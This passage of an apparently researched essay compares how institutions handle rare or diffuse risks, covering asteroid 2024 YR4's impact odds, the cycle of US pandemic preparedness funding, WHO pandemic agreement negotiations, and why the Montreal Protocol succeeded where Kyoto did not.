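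In 2004 astronomers already had both scales, but neither the warning network nor the planning group existed. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes the planetary defense community of 2024 as much more structured and better prepared. The added structure changed who was told and how quickly. This made no difference to either outcome, because both asteroids were always going to miss, but it would matter if an asteroid were going to hit.

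### The Moon

After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same day in 2032 rose to 3.8 percent as the orbit became clearer, and then to 4.3 percent after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025. The impact would have released about 6.5 megatons and made a crater about 1 km across, according to *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). Debris could have endangered satellites and any astronauts on or near the Moon. Yet no threshold applied, because neither NASA's planetary defense office nor the warning network has instructions to monitor lunar impacts.

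Astronomers pursued the question anyway, using the Webb telescope to find the asteroid again on February 18 and 26, 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculate that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's center, give or take 800 km, and rule out any impact on the Earth in the next 100 years. NASA (2026) stressed that astronomers now knew the asteroid's path more precisely, but the path itself had not changed.

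### Why the probability rises before it collapses

The figures for the Moon show how the chance of an impact can rise even when the asteroid is going to miss. After the 2025 observations, the best estimate of the asteroid's position along one line had a standard error of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if its true position lay in a stretch between 8,500 and 11,130 km from that estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of this is 4.2 percent, almost exactly NASA's figure. The table shows what would happen if new observations reduced the error but left the best estimate unchanged.

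| Standard error (km) | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.5% |
| 5,000 | 3.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.001% |

As the error in the asteroid's predicted position shrinks, it at first rules out mostly positions far from the Moon, so the Moon takes up a larger share of those that remain. Later the range becomes so narrow that the Moon falls outside it, and the chance of impact drops to almost zero. In reality, the 2026 observations reduced the error to 720 km and also moved the best estimate about 11,600 km farther from the Moon, so the chance went straight from 4.3 percent to zero. The narrowing range also explains the Earth figures of early 2025, when the probability of impact rose for more than seven weeks and then fell sharply within a few days.

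If astronomers have calculated the odds correctly, a 3 percent chance of impact still means a 97 percent chance of a miss, even when the estimate has risen from 1 percent to 2 to 3. Someone who sees that rise may misread it as a trend and expect 4 and 5 percent to follow. If the odds are correct, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach the 1 percent threshold should turn out to be harmless. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to prepare for a real impact.

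### False alarms and public trust

Binzel, the scale's creator, says in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that by 2005 warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, which was "the opposite of what was intended". Yeomans adds that the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next, which hurt the agency's credibility. Astronomers rewrote the descriptions of the levels to emphasize that further tracking usually lowers an asteroid's rating to 0.

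Benny Peiser, a British researcher, thought new wording would not be enough. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, he argues that both scales flag asteroids before the data can show where they are going, and that the reliability of the data matters more to the public than probability or size. This is a fair criticism of the Torino Scale, on which a level 3 based on a few days of observations looks the same as one based on months. However, astronomers also use early flags to decide which asteroids to observe. In 2024 the flag came too late for the radar operators to observe the asteroid.

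Specialists expected the 2025 rise in the odds of impact. On January 22 Chodas told colleagues that the chance could reach 4 or 5 percent "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". NASA said little in public at first, to avoid dramatizing a risk that would probably disappear, while ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1 percent chance of impact means a 99 percent chance of a miss. In The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, chief scientist Bruce Betts told readers that the odds often go up before they fall to zero. Announcing the likely rise in advance seems the best way to keep the public's trust, since people can then see the astronomers' forecast come true.

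In its review, NASA judged public relations generally a success, because information reached the public openly and what NASA and ESA provided was accurate. Most news coverage was also factual, though one newspaper redrew a map of where the asteroid might fall to include several more countries, and smaller papers copied it. Accurate coverage does not show whether the public trusted astronomers more or less afterward, and NASA was judging its own work. The question will come up more often as new telescopes find more asteroids. Experts Borzych consulted expect between several level 1 cases a year and one a month. Binzel, quoted in *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, thinks low levels will become common and "not particularly newsworthy".

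### What the method needs

The method depends first on known physics. Gravity almost entirely determines an asteroid's path, and astronomers can calculate its effect years ahead. Sunlight also pushes a small asteroid slightly by warming its surface, which then gives off heat, but de Wit and colleagues found that this added only 5 percent to the uncertainty about 2024 YR4 in 2032. Predictions become much less reliable after an asteroid passes close to Earth, because the encounter magnifies small errors in the calculated orbit.

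Astronomers also need a background risk to compare each new asteroid with, which they can calculate by estimating how many asteroids of each size exist and how often one hits. As the Palermo calculation shows, these estimates can differ by a factor of more than 20. The notification rules don't depend on them because they use only the asteroid's own impact probability and size.

Finally, more observation has to narrow the probability. For most asteroids it does so within days or weeks, and astronomers can collect the data by telescope without waiting for an impact. Observation can't narrow the probability when astronomers lose track of an asteroid. In 2002 Chesley and colleagues listed nine lost objects for which nobody could rule out an impact.

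These conditions made it possible to agree on the 1 percent rule years before anyone found 2024 YR4. At the peak, three centers working separately put the chance of impact at 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 percent, all above the threshold. If their estimates had differed a hundredfold, officials would have had to choose which experts to believe before applying the rule.

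## Pandemics: a familiar danger and a cycle of panic and neglect

Public health experts have long described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding rises after an outbreak and falls once news coverage fades. If people neglect rare dangers mainly because they have never experienced them, preparation for pandemics should have become much stronger after 2020 and stayed that way. Almost every adult remembers COVID-19, whereas nobody alive has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth. The United States has gone through four alarms over outbreaks since 2001, and its budgets show how closely funding has followed the cycle.

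### Anthrax letters and bird flu

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news offices, and five people died. The federal health department had $324 million for defense against biological weapons that fiscal year, $2.98 billion the next year and $4.04 billion in 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that many of the country's roughly 2,000 laboratories upgraded their equipment, hired staff and arranged to be available around the clock, but the surge in laboratory spending was brief.

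The second alarm came from H5N1, a strain of bird flu that often killed the people it infected but had not caused a pandemic. It spread from Asia to Europe in 2005, and by late 2007 it had infected more than 330 people worldwide and killed over half of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). Hurricane Katrina also raised doubts in 2005 about whether the United States was ready for any disaster. That November, the White House asked for $7.1 billion, mostly to expand vaccine production, and Congress granted $6.1 billion in two emergency bills. The table shows the health department's share and its regular pandemic flu funds.

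| Fiscal year | Pandemic flu funds ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 |
| 2005 | 182 |
| 2006 | 5,683 |
| 2007 | 100 |

Much of the fall in 2007 reflects when Congress approved the money rather than sudden neglect. The White House had wanted $2.3 billion of the emergency money for 2007, but Congress approved it early, in June 2006. Counting that sum in 2007 instead gives totals of about $3.4 billion for 2006 and $2.4 billion for 2007.

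The larger problem was that the money was temporary. Most of it went into an account for one-time or short-term activities, so the department soon had to ask for more. In 2007 Congress put $625 million for pandemic flu into an Iraq war funding bill, but President Bush vetoed the bill in a dispute over withdrawing troops. The version that became law left the flu money out. That November Bush vetoed the regular health budget, which contained another $764 million for pandemic flu. Preparedness money was a small part of much larger bills, so it could disappear because of disputes that had little to do with disease.

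The bird flu alarm also led to a more lasting result, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Congress passed in 2006. The act made the health department responsible for leading the medical response to national emergencies. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which buys vaccines and drugs for emergencies and pays companies to finish developing them. Few other customers want such products before an outbreak.

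Grants to states and hospitals, which pay for the people who would handle an outbreak, did less well. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* (Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) found that the main grant program for state and local health departments had shrunk by 40 percent since its peak in fiscal year 2006. Those departments had lost more than 51,000 jobs since 2008, though the recession probably accounts for many of them. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* reports that the hospital preparedness budget fell from $515 million in 2003 to $275.5 million in 2020.

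### White House offices after Ebola and COVID-19

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa and caused a few isolated cases in the United States. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money that December. The next emergency, Zika, showed the weakness of waiting for Congress each time, as the White House asked for money in February 2016 and Congress didn't approve it until September. Watson and colleagues describe how patients in Florida, where mosquitoes were already spreading the virus, waited weeks for test results because the state had too little laboratory capacity.

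After Ebola, the Obama administration also set up a unit for global health security and biodefense in the National Security Council, which advises the president. According to *Invited commentary*, an article on the American response to COVID-19, the unit dated from 2015 and was largely disbanded in 2018. The Trump administration merged the unit's work into a team that also handled weapons proliferation, and officials defended this as a reorganization that kept the expertise. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security*, President Biden restored the unit in 2021, after COVID-19 had arrived.

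In 2022 Congress tried to make such an office harder to close by requiring one by law, the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. It was to coordinate the many agencies involved in an outbreak. Estimates of its staff size vary. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, Time reported 18 in January 2025, and a former co-leader of the office, writing for Think Global Health, recalls more than 20.

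All three agree that the office then shrank. More than half of the staff left around President Trump's second inauguration, while bird flu was spreading among cattle and poultry and infecting farm workers. The new administration inherited six people, and the last had left by the end of June 2025. In July the head of the separate biosecurity team at the National Security Council resigned, leaving that team empty too.

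The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to run it as its only staff member. The administration also returned one biosecurity specialist to the National Security Council. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness with the agencies. A former official replied that nobody can run the office alone.

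The 2022 law assigned the White House a duty and created an office there, but the next president let the office lose its staff. Like the 2005 asteroid law, the 2022 law had no effective way to make the government comply.

### The money after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, far more than the three earlier alarms combined. Yet regular grants for state and local preparedness rose only from $840 million in fiscal year 2021 to $862 million in 2022. Route Fifty's *‘Chronic Underfunding’ of Public Health Threatens Lives in US, Report Finds* (2022) puts the 2022 figure about a fifth below the 2002 level, or about half below it after adjusting for inflation. Health departments also received a large amount of emergency money in 2021, but they mostly could not use it to repair long-standing gaps.

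Many provisions of the 2006 preparedness law, which Congress had renewed in 2013 and 2019, also expired in September 2023. But the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) explains that most of these provisions only authorized spending, and Congress kept funding several of the programs. Congress also passed short extensions of some other powers, such as the power to temporarily reassign state health workers in an emergency. Agencies and manufacturers could still work, but they could plan only a short time ahead.

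In December 2024, congressional leaders included a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) in a spending bill, then removed it. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) reports that President-elect Trump's transition team had objected to the size and scope of the whole spending bill. A Democrat and a Republican introduced a new renewal bill on November 24, 2026, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The core provisions had expired three years earlier.

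The White House meanwhile wanted to spend less and leave more to the states. Its budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have cut state and local preparedness grants by 52 percent, according to ASPPH, the association of public health schools. Murphy describes an executive order that would also make states responsible for judging their own readiness, including their supplies of protective equipment. McGill (2026) reports in *White House budget would imperil already-strained public health system* that the 2027 proposal again included deep cuts to emergency preparedness.

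Congress kept a large part of the program going. The budget it passed in early 2026 gave $3.7 billion to the health department's preparedness office. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, this includes $1 billion for BARDA, $1 billion for the national stockpile of medical supplies, and $850 million for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological and other weapons.

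### What lasted between emergencies

These sums are a serious objection to the idea that pandemics are neglected. American pandemic policy is weak only relative to the size of the danger. Before COVID-19, the White House requested $13.6 billion for all health security programs in fiscal year 2019, a cut of only 4 percent, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). That broad total includes military programs, but it was about 90 times what the White House requested for planetary defense that year.

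Some improvements also lasted. Watson and colleagues cite federal reports that by 2017 nearly every health department could call up emergency staff, plan with hospitals and distribute drugs, which was not the case before 2001. In 2022 Congress wrote into law some of the programs agencies started during COVID-19. Federal spending on global health security reached $1.67 billion in fiscal year 2021 and was still $1.49 billion in 2023, which KFF describes as higher than historical levels.

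Vaccines are the clearest improvement. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. One reason for the speed was messenger RNA, a technology that gives the body instructions for making part of a virus. A manufacturer can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions and keeping most of the production process. But governments can abandon such progress. In August 2025 the US health department canceled 22 messenger RNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

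Programs that fund products seem to have lasted better than those that fund staff. The stockpile and BARDA each still receive about $1 billion a year, while the state grants have lost half their value and the White House offices have emptied twice. A stockpile can last through years of inattention as long as someone replaces the expired drugs, but a trained team breaks up as soon as its funding stops. Companies that sell vaccines to the government also have a reason to defend those budgets, and Dreier suspected a similar motive at the laboratory that built DART. Murphy describes a panel on renewing the law at which a biotechnology trade association executive praised BARDA and BioShield, while a Pennsylvania health official asked for steady grants. That panel is only one example, and the explanation for the difference in funding remains a guess.

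A stockpile is also of limited use if nobody can distribute it. *Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies at Risk* (Trust for America's Health, May 2026) found wide differences in how ready the states were, and warned that federal staff cuts and canceled grants could weaken all of them. Trust for America's Health campaigns for more public health spending, so it has reason to stress the gaps, but the cuts are not in dispute.

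### What people learned from COVID-19

COVID-19 barely changed the share of British people who consider a pandemic a likely cause of human extinction. In 2016, 27 percent named a pandemic in a poll by the research company YouGov. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults to pick up to three likely causes in January 2022, after nearly two years of COVID-19, and 30 percent chose a pandemic, a difference that YouGov notes is within the margin of error. The share choosing climate change rose from 31 to 42 percent over the same period.

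People could have learned from COVID-19 without concluding that a pandemic could kill everyone, since it killed only a small fraction of those it infected. Support for preparation did rise. In 2022, 84 percent of respondents wanted the government to make contingency plans for a pandemic, up 11 points from 2016 and the highest share for any threat on the list. For asteroids, the figure was 57 percent. Respondents give up nothing by saying they want a plan, however, and the American election results suggest that voters may not reward a government for making one.

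Experience may also have led people to underestimate how severe a pandemic can be. People tend to estimate an unknown quantity by starting from a familiar number and adjusting it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. For pandemics, the familiar number is now the death toll of COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly, or 0.2 percent of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive, or 2.8 percent. The same share of today's population would be more than 200 million people. Someone who treats COVID-19 as the worst case, as residents of flood plains do with the last flood, would underestimate the death toll of a repeat of 1918 by a factor of about 15.

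YouGov did not ask how deadly the next pandemic might be, so its polls cannot show whether people make this mistake. The American preparedness law offers better evidence that recent events shape preparation. When Congress renewed the law in 2013, after an influenza pandemic that mainly affected children, it added provisions for treating children. When it renewed the law again in 2019, after Ebola and Zika, it added programs against infectious diseases. Each change was sensible, but responding to the last outbreak in this way prepares a country best for another like it.

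### Anger about the response

The response to COVID-19 included closed schools, lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Asteroid defense has never required anything comparable of the public. In the United States, anger about the pandemic measures turned against the agencies responsible for preparation. BioPharma Dive describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention became a political target over lockdowns and vaccination policy.

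Renewal of the preparedness law also suffered. Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) reports that members of Congress called renewal a must early in 2023, but that disputes over COVID-19 then overshadowed questions about stockpiles and drug shortages. Partisanship was only one cause. The Congressional Research Service describes a more ordinary disagreement over whether the bill should also address drug shortages, and Murphy blames the bill's length and the struggle to fund the government at all.

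By 2026 parts of the government were avoiding even the word "preparedness". The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) told its staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. The White House, defending its record to NOTUS, promised to learn from "the damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates".

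British voters were much less divided about planning, which 87 percent of Conservatives and 91 percent of Labour voters supported. People can therefore disagree about how to respond to a pandemic and still agree on preparing for one. Fatigue is harder to measure than partisanship. The British poll found strong support for planning when fatigue should have been high, although many people probably wanted to stop thinking about the pandemic and politicians had little to gain from reminding them.

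### International rules and money

The International Health Regulations, which countries revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, are the main binding rules on epidemics. They require governments to build basic systems for detecting outbreaks and to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting a committee of experts. There is no numerical threshold for this decision like the 1 percent rule for asteroids. Most countries missed the original 2012 deadline for building their systems, and WHO has no power to penalize them.

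In June 2024 countries amended the regulations to add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and the changes took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

Pandemic preparedness has lacked money much more than rules. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing the world for pandemics would take about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened that year to help poorer countries pay for laboratories, surveillance and health workers. Its first two rounds of grants, awarded by the end of 2024, totaled $885 million, or about 8 percent of one year's estimated need. Other lenders and the countries themselves added money to the same projects, so the grants understate the total investment the fund helped bring about.

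### The missing annex

On May 20, 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, though it does not yet bind any country. Countries cannot sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, and then 60 of them have to ratify it. The negotiators also included a provision stating that WHO gains no authority to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates, a sign of how much the arguments over COVID-19 worried them.

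Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence, which companies need to design tests and vaccines. In return, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Many poorer countries remember that richer ones bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and they want the benefits guaranteed before they share samples.

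African countries have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that found them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, explains that under this plan a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement with that country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Some negotiators object that companies can find the sequences elsewhere anyway. Pakistan answered that "availability somewhere" is not the same as lawful, traceable access. Both sides can cite COVID-19, since a slow exchange of data would lead to deaths everywhere, while a fast one without guarantees could leave the same countries waiting for vaccines again.

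Negotiators also disagree about basic terms. At a meeting in September 2026, they discussed which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one of the agreement's original negotiators warned that delay is dangerous (*Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, Health Policy Watch, 2026).

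After two weeks of negotiation in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The countries had planned to finish the annex by May 2026, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives a new target of May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 spread around the world. Ratification can begin only after that.

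## Ozone loss and climate change: two diffuse risks with different outcomes

Countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol faster than the Pandemic Agreement. In 1987, after less than a year of serious negotiation, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. As with climate change, nobody could see the damage, and much of the harm would fall on people not yet born. Both risks also come from industrial gases that many countries emit and that stay in the air for decades or longer, so no country can solve either problem alone. The ozone agreement therefore shows that a diffuse risk doesn't always draw a weak response.

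### Spray cans and skin cancer

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people, and later also used them as the propellant in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain of reactions. The idea was only a theory, but it quickly worried Americans, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1971 other researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer, and one estimate was that each 1 percent loss would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

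American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

Most Europeans paid little attention to the same theory, and their governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain was especially reluctant to regulate, because CFC exports earned it foreign currency and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers, had great influence on the government.

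### The hole and the treaty

In 1985 a study reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. The ozone "hole" still contains some ozone; Kovac explains in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* that scientists define it as the area where ozone drops below 220 Dobson units, a measure of all the ozone overhead. This definition let them map the hole, which by 1987 was as large as the United States. A gradual change in the chemistry of the air now had a shape and a location, so people could picture part of a diffuse risk.

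DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions in 1986, although it still saw no imminent hazard. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear. Chemists had made progress on safe substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had its reputation to protect. A treaty would also create a world market for substitutes, in which American firms expected to have an advantage. European officials suspected that those firms had already developed substitutes in secret.

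President Reagan's advisers were divided over CFC controls until his Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The United States then proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. Negotiators compromised in Montreal in September 1987 on a 50 percent cut by 1998. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts, and a fund that started with $400 million helped them pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

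The negotiators knew that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply, and a major assessment in 1986 had concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses elsewhere. They did not yet have firm proof that CFCs had caused the hole. Sunstein includes a NASA panel's report, which named CFCs as the primary cause, among the studies that helped bring about the treaty. But the report came out in 1988, after the signing, so it can only have helped with the stricter limits that came later, beginning with a 1990 agreement to phase out CFCs.

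Every country has now ratified the protocol, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis* cites a UN-backed study that found countries had phased out almost 99 percent of the banned substances. The ozone layer's recovery takes much longer than the phase-out because the chemicals last for decades. Their level high over Antarctica has fallen by only about a third since 2000, and scientists expect the ozone there to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

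The 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). One small hole is weak evidence of recovery because the size varies a lot from year to year, but recent holes have also tended to form later and close earlier. WMO now worries about losing the ability to track the recovery because the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

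The treaty has also become a climate policy. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and a later amendment requires countries to reduce them. WMO expects this to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Climate change on the four measures

Governments began to organize against climate change at almost the same time. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists assess published research for governments. That December the UN General Assembly called the climate a "common concern of mankind". The panel still exists, and countries have met every year since the mid-1990s to negotiate. Governments therefore have a good deal of standing capacity on climate change, at least for studying and discussing the problem.

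Climate treaties are weaker than the ozone treaties. In the Framework Convention of 1992, countries agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions, mainly because the United States refused them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to reduce their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. It required nothing of developing countries and had no trade penalties. The United States never ratified it, and many countries that did were far from their targets in 2003. Canada's emissions, for example, had risen 24 percent since 1990, compared with 13 percent for the United States.

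Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, and UNEP estimates that its departure will add about 0.1°C of warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

The response to climate change is strongest in funding and tested countermeasures. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts public and private climate spending at just over $2 trillion in 2024 and about $2.06 trillion in 2025. It also reports that the cost of electricity fell by about 90 percent for solar and 70 percent for onshore wind between 2010 and 2024. Most new large renewable plants are now cheaper than new fossil fuel plants, so the main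 countermeasure works and often pays for itself.

About $750 billion of the 2024 total came from public sources. Most of that came from development banks and state-owned banks and companies, which often expect to earn the money back. Governments themselves provided $140 billion.

Even this smaller sum, governments' direct climate spending, is nearly 300 times the combined budgets of NASA's planetary defense program and ESA's whole Space Safety program. Those budgets total roughly half a billion dollars a year, and only part of ESA's program concerns asteroids. The comparison somewhat overstates the policy response to climate change, because an electric car or a solar panel is useful even to a buyer who doesn't care about warming, while an asteroid telescope has few other uses. But the gap would be smaller if people paid only for protection against threats they could picture.

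### Is the response weak for the size of the danger?

Estimates of climate damage vary so much that they support opposite conclusions about whether current climate spending is justified. In an influential estimate from around 2000, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the total cost of climate change at about $4 trillion in present value. If that were right, a few years of current spending would exceed all the damage, even after adjusting for inflation. The British government's Stern Review of 2006 instead projected losses of 5 to 20 percent of world GDP, compared with current climate spending of about 2 percent.

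Governments' own goals are a less disputed standard, and by that standard the response is weak. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs to spend at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, three times what it spends now. Emissions are also still rising, and reached 58.4 billion tons in 2025, according to UNEP's latest report on the gap between pledges and goals, whose summary is reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). To limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Their new pledges, if carried out in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent, at most a third of what is needed.

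UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that national commitments would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century, and policies already in place to 2.8°C. When countries signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for around 4°C, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Climate policy and cheaper technology have therefore probably prevented a good deal of warming, but much less than governments said they wanted.

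### What each treaty would have cost the United States

Sunstein explains the different fates of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols mainly by what American officials thought each would cost and achieve for their own country. The table shows the estimates he uses, in billions of dollars. The Montreal figures are EPA estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars, and the Kyoto figures are based on Nordhaus and Boyer's work, in 1990 dollars.

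| For the United States | Montreal, with other countries | Montreal limits, alone | Kyoto, with other countries | Kyoto limits, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Most of the Montreal Protocol's benefits came from preventing about five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The United States used so many CFCs that it would have gained even by acting alone, but without the treaty the protection would have lasted only several decades. The EPA expected the ozone layer to lose 15.7 percent by 2050 without controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 percent under the treaty. By 2100, the corresponding losses would be 50, 49 and 1.2 percent.

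For this reason, Sunstein argues, ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each does better by leaving the work to others. Kyoto did not solve a prisoner's dilemma either, since on these figures the United States would have lost even if every other party had complied. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Its exemption of China and India was obvious even without such studies. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action on ozone in 1987, but ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

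Climate change was also a harder problem because the largest emitters expected to suffer relatively little. In the estimates Sunstein cites, 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its GDP and Africa 3.9 percent, but the United States only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent, while Russia would gain. The United States and China together produced about 35 percent of the world's carbon dioxide in 2000. Orszag and Dinan (2008), two economists at the Congressional Budget Office, agreed that a well-designed global system could make cuts cheaper, but said it would do much less to change who benefits from them.

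The table probably exaggerates the difference between the two problems. The Montreal analysis used a relatively low discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future benefits. A low rate makes deaths prevented in the next century count for much more, and Sunstein acknowledges that it would also greatly increase the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Kyoto's benefits were small partly because its limits were weak, so the figures show that this treaty was a bad bargain for Americans, but not that a stronger one would have been. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that Sunstein underestimates a more basic difference, which is that a much broader range of activities causes climate change, so dealing with it takes wider and deeper measures than replacing a few chemicals.

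Sunstein predicted that the United States would join a serious climate treaty only if the costs seemed lower or the benefits higher. Clean energy has since become far cheaper, yet the country left the Paris Agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden, and left again when Trump returned. National costs and benefits did not change quickly enough to explain these reversals. They may explain why no president could get the Kyoto Protocol through the Senate, but party politics explains more of what has happened since.

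### Why warming did not frighten Americans

Sunstein also gives a psychological explanation. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and people connect it with sunbathing and other things they enjoy. Losing the Earth's "protective shield" was a vivid idea too, and giving up spray cans took little sacrifice. Warming had no comparable image or illness, and most people knew it from statistics instead of experience. In 2006 Americans ranked the environment twelfth among the country's problems. They ranked climate change ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer, even though countries had agreed to phase out CFCs 16 years earlier. Strong majorities opposed higher taxes on gasoline and electricity to reduce warming. Sunstein thought it might take "a kind of September 11 for climate change" to alter these attitudes.

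The timing supports only part of this explanation. American consumers abandoned spray cans years before anyone reported an ozone hole, so the image of the hole cannot have caused their first reaction, although the fear of cancer could have. But skin cancer was as easy to picture in London as in New York, and the British public was still largely indifferent when Americans were changing what they bought. On climate change the two sides switched places, with European governments asking for strict limits and the United States resisting them. Vividness can't easily explain why countries facing the same risk react so differently.

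National costs explain that contrast better. Britain had CFC exports to protect in the 1980s, but Kyoto required relatively little of Britain or Germany. By 1997 Germany's emissions were already 10 percent below the 1990 level, largely because East German industry had collapsed, and Britain's were 5 percent below. But costs alone don't explain why millions of American shoppers gave up a convenient product because of an unproven theory.

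Public fear also made the ozone treaty cheaper. Before governments negotiated it, shoppers had stopped buying CFC sprays, which shrank the market and left producers with less to lose from regulation and more reason to look for substitutes. Consumers could take no similar first step on climate change, because fossil fuels heated their homes and ran their cars, and in the 1990s the alternatives were expensive.

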